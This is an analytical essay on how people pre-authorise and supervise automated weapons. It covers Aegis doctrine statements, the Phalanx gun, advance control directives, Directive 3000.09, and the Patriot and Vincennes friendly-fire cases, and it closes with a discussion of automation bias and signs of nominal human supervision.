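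Neither an officer nor a machine is well suited to make a decision that is fast, grave and unfamiliar, because the officer cannot decide in time and nobody knows how the machine will perform. Most of the useful work has to be done beforehand. The force can place its sensors to detect the missile sooner, the commander can keep the ship away from traffic that the machine might misidentify, and the people who approve the firing rules can limit the machine to launching decoys unless a track meets much stricter conditions.

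## Writing the rules under which a machine may react

The oldest way to divide anticipation from reaction is for a person to write a condition and a machine to act when the condition is met. With a contact mine, someone predicts that enemy ships will use a channel and lays the mine there, and it explodes instantly, without an operator, when a hull strikes it. But because contact is the only condition, it will also explode if a hospital ship strikes it, perhaps years after the war has ended.

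A pre-authorisation adds limits that the mine lacks: which objects the machine may act against, where, for how long and with what. People deliberate when they write the rule, so they use none of the time available for reacting, which is a large advantage against a fast missile. However, the machine's behaviour can improve only as fast as people can rewrite the rule.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

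The best-known example at sea is Aegis, the combat system that connects the radar, computers and missile launchers on many American and allied warships. Its crews can store "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that the computer can carry out, unlike doctrine in the usual sense of written guidance on how to fight. The "if" part lists things the ship can measure about a track, such as its speed, height, range and course, and whether it answers an electronic identification request. The "then" part is the computer's response, which may be to label the track, alert an operator or engage the track.

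Public descriptions of Aegis differ on the names and number of its operating modes but agree on their range. At one end, operators take each step towards an engagement themselves. In the middle, the system prepares the engagement, but an operator must act before a missile launches. At the other end, the system fires at any track that fits an active statement unless the crew stop it. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons, calls this last mode Auto-Special in a 2018 book. The crew can also block launches with a fire-inhibit switch. The thresholds in real statements are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well they distinguish missiles from airliners.

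The statement determines which tracks qualify, and the mode determines what happens if the humans do nothing, so the same statement can produce a recommendation in one mode and a launch in another. A loosely written statement does little harm while an officer reviews every recommendation, and crews may prefer it that way so that they miss nothing. If the captain then switches to automatic without tightening the statement, the ship will fire at tracks that the officer would have rejected. Switching to automatic is in effect a decision to use force against tracks that have not yet appeared, so the captain needs to read the active statements first.

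Doctrine statements also help a crew adapt. A captain who learns that enemy missiles now fly higher can change a threshold without waiting for new software. A crew can prepare one set of statements for a peacetime passage near an air route and another for war in open water. The drawback for the wider force is that ships that began with the same rules may end up with different ones, and a commander ashore may not know what each ship would fire at.

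### Close-in guns

Some weapons have to fire before a person could consider the individual target. Ships carry the American Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radar, to destroy missiles that have got past their other defences. In automatic operation it searches, tracks, assesses the threat and fires without further orders, correcting its aim by tracking its own bullets. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 km. A missile covers that distance in 1.7 s at 900 m/s and in 5 s at 300 m/s, so an officer who needs 15 s would be too late in either case. People can decide only when to switch automatic operation on and off.

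Such a crude rule can be tolerable because it covers so little, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed from 1.5 km away. But other ships can produce objects that nobody considered when writing the rule. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, though a later Pentagon account reported no injuries. Both ships' defences had worked more or less as their makers intended, but the rule for the frigate's gun had no condition covering another ship's decoys.

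### What a pre-authorisation must state

Suppose the ship near the strait expects an attack tonight, and its officers write the following rule. The figures are invented.

| Item | What the rule states |
|---|---|
| Object class | A track below 50 m, faster than 250 m/s, on course to pass within 2 km of the ship, that does not answer an identification request |
| Area | Within 25 km of the ship, except the sector that contains the air route |
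| Duration | Six hours from the moment the captain activates the rule |
| Permitted response | Any number of decoys; at most two interceptors for each track |
| Suspension | A friendly aircraft reports that it is flying low in the area, or the radar fails a self-test |
| Veto | The captain or the air defence officer, using the inhibit switch |
| Lost communications | If the ship loses headquarters, the rule continues until its six hours end; if the launcher loses the officers' console, it may release decoys but no interceptors |
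| Expiry | The end of the patrol, or earlier if the ship's software or the intelligence estimate changes |

A radar measures height and speed but not hostility, so whoever writes the rule can't define the object class as "enemy missiles" and has to choose measurable features that usually go with hostility. Most of the rule's mistakes will come from cases where the features and hostility don't coincide. The rule has a separate duration and expiry date because they guard against different errors. The six-hour limit on duration stops a captain from accidentally leaving the ship in automatic, and the expiry date makes somebody rewrite the rule after the conditions behind it have changed.

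The rule also needs separate entries for losing contact with headquarters and losing contact with the officers' console. A captain on board can still stop the firing when a ship loses its headquarters, but nobody can stop a launcher that has lost the console. The rule therefore allows that launcher only the response that does little harm if it is wrong.

The rule looks careful, but here are two situations that its author did not foresee.

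At 2115 a friendly destroyer fires an anti-ship missile at an enemy vessel beyond the strait. The missile's course takes it within 2 km of the ship. It flies low and fast and has no equipment to answer an identification request. The system fires two interceptors and destroys the missile. The rule's author had thought about friendly aircraft but not friendly missiles.

On another night the enemy sends 16 cheap target drones that fly low at 260 m/s. The system fires two of the ship's 32 interceptors at each drone, hits every drone and has no interceptors left when the real missiles arrive. Every track is hostile and every shot complies with the rule, which limits the interceptors fired at each track but not the total.

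The rule's author could patch both faults by exempting missiles that a friendly ship has announced and by capping the night's total at 20 interceptors. But an enemy who can fake an announcement could then get a missile through, and ten drones could exhaust the cap. An enemy can exploit any condition that suspends the defence if they can imitate it. Patches also make the rule harder to check. Eight yes-or-no conditions have 256 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so a crew that knows every line of the rule may still be unable to predict what the machine will do.

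An expiry time also reduces the risk, because it gives the situation less time to change from what the rule's author assumed. Suppose that in any hour there is a 2% chance that some fact behind the rule stops being true, perhaps because a friendly ship moves into the area. If the hours are independent, the chance that all the facts still hold after T hours is 0.98ᵀ, which is about 89% after six hours, 62% after a day and 23% after three days. A captain who wants to be at least 90% confident that the facts still hold must review the rule about every five hours. The 2% is a guess, and in practice changes come in clusters, as when fighting starts, but the calculation shows why a rule that was sound when written should not stay in force until somebody objects.

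The time it takes to rewrite a rule matters as much as how long the rule stays current. If an enemy changes tactics every 14 days and the force needs 10 days to notice the change and redraft, test and approve a new rule, the machine runs an up-to-date rule for only 4 days in every 14. The machine reacts within a fraction of a second throughout, so the force would gain more from approving rules faster than from buying a faster launcher.

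### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a formal document called an "advance control directive". She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would similarly record people's decisions about an autonomous system for periods when they cannot follow or direct it.

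She is concerned with periods when one person has too many machines to watch at once, when a machine acts too fast for anyone to follow, or when it acts so slowly that its supervisor's attention fades, as with an underwater vehicle that crosses an empty ocean for weeks. She proposes that planners change the tempo in simulation, slowing down a fast engagement until people can work through each decision and speeding up a slow voyage until its decisions come at a human pace. A commander would do this with lawyers, technical and operational experts, simulation specialists and decision scientists, and would then sign the directive.

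Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

- a description of the system, including its weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions the directive assumes;
- the missions it authorises and their parameters;
- the legal framework;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer;
- safety procedures;
- what to do with a damaged machine;
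- records for review afterwards.

This covers responsibility and record-keeping much better than the invented rule above. It has no separate entry for a veto or expiry, though the mission parameters and safety procedures could include them. Devitt also wants planners to decide what the machine will not do and to be accountable for that too. Her example is an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help, but helping would reveal its position.

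Her central claim is that deliberation beforehand can have the same moral and legal weight as a decision made in the moment. She argues that people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, knew the circumstances and were able to act on their intentions. Slow, reflective reasoning serves these conditions best, but training can speed up only habitual responses. Nobody reflects in a fast engagement, though the same people can do so a week earlier, with advice and without fear. People also feel responsible for delayed effects of their actions, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. A commander could therefore decide in advance and be responsible for what the machine does later.

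Without a written rule, the decision on the ship falls to an officer who may have only seconds to weigh the evidence. A rule that six people argued over for a week could easily reflect more judgement than the officer's decision.

The weak point of a rule written in advance is that its author cannot fully know the circumstances in which it will be applied. In the invented example, the author could know how enemy missiles usually fly, but not that a destroyer would fire across the ship's bow at 2115. An officer at the console judges one track, while the author judges a policy for a whole class of tracks, and a good policy may still be wrong for a particular track. This matters under the law of war because whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm depends on who is near the target when it happens.

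Devitt reports discouraging evidence from medicine. Advance care directives have had some use, for example with dementia patients, but much research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She warns that anyone planning for machines in war should expect similar problems.

She replies that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can have narrow limits, so planners may be able to predict some of their functions well enough. The close-in gun supports this point. She adds that the machine will not reconsider the agreement or depart from the actions it authorises. That is less reassuring, because the doctors and relatives who apply a medical directive at the bedside can notice that the patient wrote it with a different illness in mind. With a launcher, nobody makes that check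 unless the rule sends doubtful cases to an officer.

The analogy also has a problem with consent, because patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive sends force against other people who have not agreed to it. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders risk nothing by signing, and answers that they risk legal liability and moral injury (lasting distress over having done wrong). Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not give the directive the kind of authority that a patient's consent provides. In the military case, that authority has to come from the law and the chain of command. Medicine can still offer a standard for preparing a directive. Devitt notes that a patient's directive carries more legal weight when the patient was well informed and discussed it with experts over time than when it followed a single conversation.

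The claim therefore seems to hold when the relevant facts are stable or the machine can check them itself. Missile defence in open water comes close to meeting this condition. An attack on a building does not, because civilians may have entered since the commander signed the directive, and the weapon may be unable to detect them. Devitt does not say which weapons would meet this condition. She claims only that if a particular use is justified, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification.

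Devitt also holds that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information are not free enough to be responsible for the result. A ship's captain should therefore see the system's error rates, including those for unfamiliar tracks, before activating a rule. Being this well informed is harder for senior commanders, who Devitt says should understand the directive for every system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. A commander of 20 ships running ten rules each would have to understand 200 rules. Devitt allows senior leaders a summary of the main decision points, but a summary may well omit the detail that later causes an accident.

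### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that American diplomats at the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate in 2016, because the right level depends on the situation. The policy thus leaves room for people to exercise judgement by writing and activating a rule instead of approving individual targets.

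Some of its provisions match items in the invented rule. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

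The Department of Defense distinguishes weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Definition | Closest Aegis mode |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | An operator must act before the missile leaves |
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention | Includes the category below |
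| Operator-supervised autonomous | As above, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | Automatic fire under an active doctrine statement |

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed ships or occupied installations against attacks that are urgent or involve more missiles than the crew could otherwise handle. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which would include an incoming missile. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and commanders may not use them for other purposes without the three officials' approval.

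The exemption covers intercepting a missile but not firing automatically at the base or ship that launched it. This is consistent with the earlier argument for requiring human approval of counter-attacks.

It is harder to see how a close-in gun meets the definition of operator supervision. An operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage only if there is time to notice a problem, and the gun may finish its burst in two seconds. In practice, the operator can prevent the next burst. The weapons exempt from senior review therefore include those that people are least able to supervise. The best defence of the exemption is that these weapons protect people on board, fire at a narrow class of objects and have been in service for decades. That defence is weaker if a navy applies the exemption to a long-range interceptor near an air route.

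Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the directive also requires tests to show that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. Both provisions are sensible, but they are in tension because each new review keeps the old rule in use longer. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

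Somebody must also notice when a rule no longer suits the conditions it runs in. An expiry condition such as "earlier if the intelligence estimate changes" is useless if nobody has the job of watching for the change. The directive calls for monitoring after a weapon enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors asked officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a related policy, a set of six guidelines from 2021. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and four said that their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that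 monitoring is a weak spot.

### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

The US president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

Whether the department met that deadline is unconfirmed. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and the January 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are known. The human-judgement standard and the exemption for defensive weapons may have changed since then, so a designer should check for a newer text before relying on either.

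The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. This is a hard standard for a written firing rule to meet, and the invented rule failed it as soon as a friendly missile appeared. The White House also wants guarantees that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore could not veto a firing rule, but it also could not issue an urgent correction on its own authority.

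*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the updated directive define autonomous weapons to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The case for this is good because if a program ashore decides which of five ships should fire at which track, a review of each ship's launcher would miss the rule for that decision. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not currently cover such a program.

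Just Security is more concerned with the phrase "specific target group", which decides whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if they hit something unlawful. At 40 km/h a tank can travel about 13 km in 20 minutes, so each could be anywhere in an area of up to 560 square kilometres, along with other vehicles that look like it. A pre-authorisation with a five-minute limit would have expired before the drones arrived.

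Meanwhile, other parts of the Pentagon have been speeding up approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on counter-drone weapons by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He asks for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The order does not change the rules for operational use, but similar methods would suit firing rules, since time-limited approvals let a force adapt without committing itself for years.

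The order requires officials to reuse another organisation's test results and clearances when commanders face the same threat. Applying this requirement to firing rules would need care because, as the expected-loss calculation showed, the right allocation between commanders and machines also depends on how many harmless tracks are nearby. A rule that is safe at a desert base could be deadly at a base beside a city airport, even if the same drone threatens both.

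### The Senate's proposal and positions outside the United States

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is mostly relevant to who would write and test such rules. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, section 917 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. The section concerns organisation and would not set a standard of human judgement. It appears only in the Senate committee's bill and may not become law. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered preparations for a similar command, under the name Project Agincourt.

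A single command with specialised careers could produce better rule-writers than leaving each ship's officers to learn the work as they go. But if that command had authority over operational testing, the people who want the weapons would decide whether they work, unless someone outside the command also had to agree.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes a stricter position than the United States. Devitt reports that it wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on those that select people and apply force to them. Its 2021 position also recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. A pre-authorisation should contain much the same limits. The proposed ban would allow a gun that shoots only at missiles. Under the ICRC's wording and the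 American wording alike, it is doubtful that anyone can intervene in a "timely" way in a two-second burst.

Australia described its approach in 2019 as a system of control that runs through the whole life of a weapon. Devitt lists the stages: legal and policy limits on the design; testing and certification; guidance before deployment; the decision to deploy; and the decision to employ the weapon, which includes targeting permissions and operating parameters. After-action review can revisit any of these stages, and officials must keep a record of decisions that an auditor could follow. This approach suits written rules better than a single test of human control at the moment of firing does, because humans make most of their decisions earlier.

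No global treaty settles the matter still. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and the United Nations hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the lack of success partly to disagreement over what the term means.

### Who answers when the rule works as written

Suppose a crew member died when the ship's interceptors destroyed the friendly missile, perhaps because debris fell on the destroyer. Even if the software had no fault and the officers followed their procedures, it may be wrong to conclude that no one was responsible for the death.

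The US Department of Defense's directive defines an unintended engagement by what commanders and operators meant to attack, and its definition of failure includes failures caused by unanticipated situations on the battlefield. By those definitions the rule failed, even though every line of it ran correctly. The directive does not say who is to blame. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law, and here all of them may have done so.

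The 2026 memorandum does not fill the gap. Its accountability paragraph makes commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties and privacy obligations. CSIS interprets the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command, but this is generous as to who is responsible for a wrong engagement.

In assigning blame, Devitt would look first to the commander who signed the directive. But she also accepts that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. If the commander had time to deliberate but could not have foreseen the destroyer's missile, the commander is not to blame. The officer at the console does not deserve blame either, because he or she had too little time to deliberate. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in that officer's position, who absorbs the blame for a system that he or she did not really control.

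The solution is to ask what each person could have known, and to record it before anything goes wrong. The rule's author can answer for the choice of conditions, and should have asked whether friendly missiles would meet them. Whoever approved the rule can answer for the error rate they accepted. The captain can answer for the facts on the evening of activation, including whether the destroyer's plans were available. The destroyer's commander can answer for firing across another ship's defended area without warning. In the case of the 16 drones, the author and the testers can answer for the missing cap on interceptors, since using cheap targets to exhaust a defence is an old idea.

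Each accident should also make it harder to claim that a similar one could not have been foreseen. After the *Jarrett* fired at the *Missouri*'s chaff, a navy that writes rules for automatic guns can no longer say it could not have foreseen one firing at a nearby ship's decoys. A written rule is easier to investigate than a decision made in seconds, because investigators can read it, find the missing condition and check who approved it.

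Sometimes, though, everyone will have taken reasonable care and no court would convict anyone. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and can pay compensation to the victims. But other ships may be running the same rule that night, so the pre-authorisation should name an officer who can suspend that rule across the whole force at once, before anyone has determined who was at fault.

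## How human supervision of a reacting machine fails

The firing rule for the ship near the strait gives the captain and the air defence officer a veto. The veto protects people only if one of the two notices that the machine is wrong and acts in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, trained crews were operating the US Army's Patriot air defence system when it shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that the ship's system was tracking correctly.

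### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto shots. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly would have been flying. Patriot used Safeguard's logic in lower, busier airspace, and Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, thinks the Army never fully understood the difference.

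The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown, on the night of 22 March 2003. A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began tracking it. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

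The lack of a reply looked like confirmation, but the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted type of identification request, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The classification criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

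The crew's approval therefore added little to the machine's judgement. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, and this crew had almost nothing else to check the icon against. They had a minute to decide, four times the 15 s allowed on the invented ship, but could not make much use of it with so little else to consult. The British inquiry also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

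American investigators emphasised the fault in the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired within existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed but counted the rules among the causes. The British account is more useful to a designer because a crew that follows the same rules with the same information could repeat the accident.

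After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

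A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the identification differently. It quotes a Central Command summary in which the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination centre then designated the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, people further up the chain passed on the machine's error. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

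The safeguard failed because the order to prepare was in effect also the order to fire. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls that recommendation hindsight bias. It does seem harsh to expect someone who believed that no missile had been authorised to recognise the launch, work out that the track was false and abort the interceptor within seconds.

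The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft. That is one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. A crew that approved every engagement would have been right nine times and would have had little warning before the first mistake. The Board thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

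### Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* accident was nearly the reverse of this. The ship's Aegis system recorded correct data. On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. Times below are in UTC, and those for some of the crew's actions are approximate.

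| Time | What the ship's system held | What people reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 nautical miles, with a civilian identification code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles away at 2,500 ft, climbing | The crew consult the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft; still only a civilian code | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a "possible F-14"; one of the ship's guns jams |
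| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship announces that it intends to fire at 20 miles; its superior says to warn the aircraft first; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft, climbing | Warnings continue; some of the crew later recall a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, climbing | The air warfare officer hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
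| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The ship fires two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 ft |

All 290 people on board died.

The misidentification of the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter probably began with a setting on the identification equipment. An operator could aim identification requests at a chosen area, but that area did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and the supervisor, not Aegis, attached its code to the airliner.

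The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that a sailor tried to check for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the flight had taken off 27 minutes late. An officer also stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark.

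The reported descent is harder to explain. A petty officer who updated the track picture reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. He was certain by then that he was watching an F-14 attack, and Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit evidence to the story they expect. The inquiry also allows for a simpler explanation, that he read out the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude.

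The air warfare officer could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. He told investigators that to him data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers, who gave most of his attention to the gunboats, relied on this officer in turn. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time.

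Estimates of how long Rogers had to decide depend on what is counted. According to Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, Rogers learned of the threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General Crist of Central Command put Rogers's actual decision window at less than a minute. Both figures are plausible, since a captain directing a gun battle cannot spend the whole interval on one aircraft. A time budget based only on speed and distance will be too generous if the same person is also running another fight.

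The senior reviewers also disagreed about whether the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought no single piece of information was likely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 ft could still attack. Crist's view seems somewhat stronger. A climb could not prove the aircraft harmless, but Rogers listed the reported descent among his reasons for firing, and Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

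The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two crew members recalled identifying it as a regular pilgrimage flight. The captain judged it no threat because it would pass clear of his ship and showed no sign of a fighter's radar. But the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it, so his judgement does not prove that a calmer crew on the *Vincennes* would have held fire.

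### What adding or removing a person would have changed

The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to decide and chose to fire. Requiring a person to approve every shot, a reasonable response to the F/A-18 accident, would therefore not have prevented that loss. The *Vincennes* case gives some support for letting the machine decide, since Fogarty's inquiry reported that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data. But Crowe notes that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. In automatic mode, the result would have depended on the firing rule. A rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that closed on the ship and ignored warnings would have destroyed Flight 655 even with accurate altitude data.

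What a person adds depends on how independently that person judges. The invented figures used earlier gave the machine a 2% chance of engaging a harmless track and the officer a 0.5% chance. If the ship fires only when both agree, and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong engagement is

0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that the officer accepts the machine's conclusion without checking it 90% of the time. The chance becomes

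0.02 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.005) = about 1.8%.

The officer's approval now prevents only about a tenth of the machine's wrong engagements. The organisation chart is the same in both cases, and the officer is equally skilled when he or she looks at the evidence.

Adding more people does not necessarily help either. Three other members of the *Vincennes* crew supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was not sure they had reached that conclusion independently. If all four were repeating something they had heard on the same internal channel, the captain had only one piece of evidence.

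### How checking turns into agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described also affected the results.

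If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could leave a crew more trusting than no course would. But soldiers may well behave differently, because the participants were members of the public who faced no danger, had no crew around them and bore no responsibility for a weapon. The experiment is stronger evidence that knowledge and trust do not rise or fall together than it is of how often an air defence officer will approve a bad shot.

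People with an automated aid can miss events they would otherwise notice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event about 59% of the time, while those without it noticed the same events about 97% of the time. Both groups had instruments that showed the correct information.

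The *Vincennes* was only partly a case of this, because the officers trusted their colleagues over the machine. But as in the experiments, they accepted a conclusion and stopped reading the evidence behind it.

Operators lose awareness because they have too little to do. They watch a working system for hours or weeks and must take over when something unusual happens. Major General Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the Patriot accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interprets the panic as the crew's scramble to work out what is happening before they can sensibly intervene. People who have not been actively doing the work detect faults later and take longer to correct them. If regaining awareness takes 40 seconds, an officer with one minute to veto an action has 20 seconds left to do so.

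Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Hawley adds that Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent. It then cut training and assigned less experienced crews to the system because it assumed that more automation required less expertise. But an operator who intervenes only in the difficult cases needs to know more about the system than one who handles the easy cases every day.

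A heavy workload, like boredom, may lead an officer to agree routinely with the machine. An officer who needs 15 s to read the evidence for each recommendation can review at most 240 an hour. If 400 arrive in that time, he or she must approve some without reading the evidence, ignore some or fall behind. A conscientious officer will probably read those that look most alarming on the machine's display, so the machine influences which of its own conclusions get checked.

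### Signs of nominal supervision

A reviewer can start checking whether supervision is real by measuring how long approvals take. If reading the track's history and checking one other source takes 15 s, and the median approval takes 4 s, at least half of approvals cannot include a full check. The median is more informative than the average because a few long discussions can raise the average even when most approvals are quick. A fast approval may still be sound if the officer had already been following the track for some minutes before the machine's recommendation, so the reviewer also needs a record of when the officer first looked at the track.

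A near-zero rejection rate is suspicious only when the machine's error rate is known and is not itself near zero. Suppose an officer approves 500 recommendations in a row. If earlier testing found that 2% of such recommendations are wrong, we would expect about ten of the 500 to be wrong. The chance that none was is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or roughly one in 24,000, so the officer has almost certainly approved mistakes. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance that all 500 were right is about 61%, and the approvals show very little. A better check is to put known false tracks into an exercise, with live launchers disconnected, and count how many the officer rejects.

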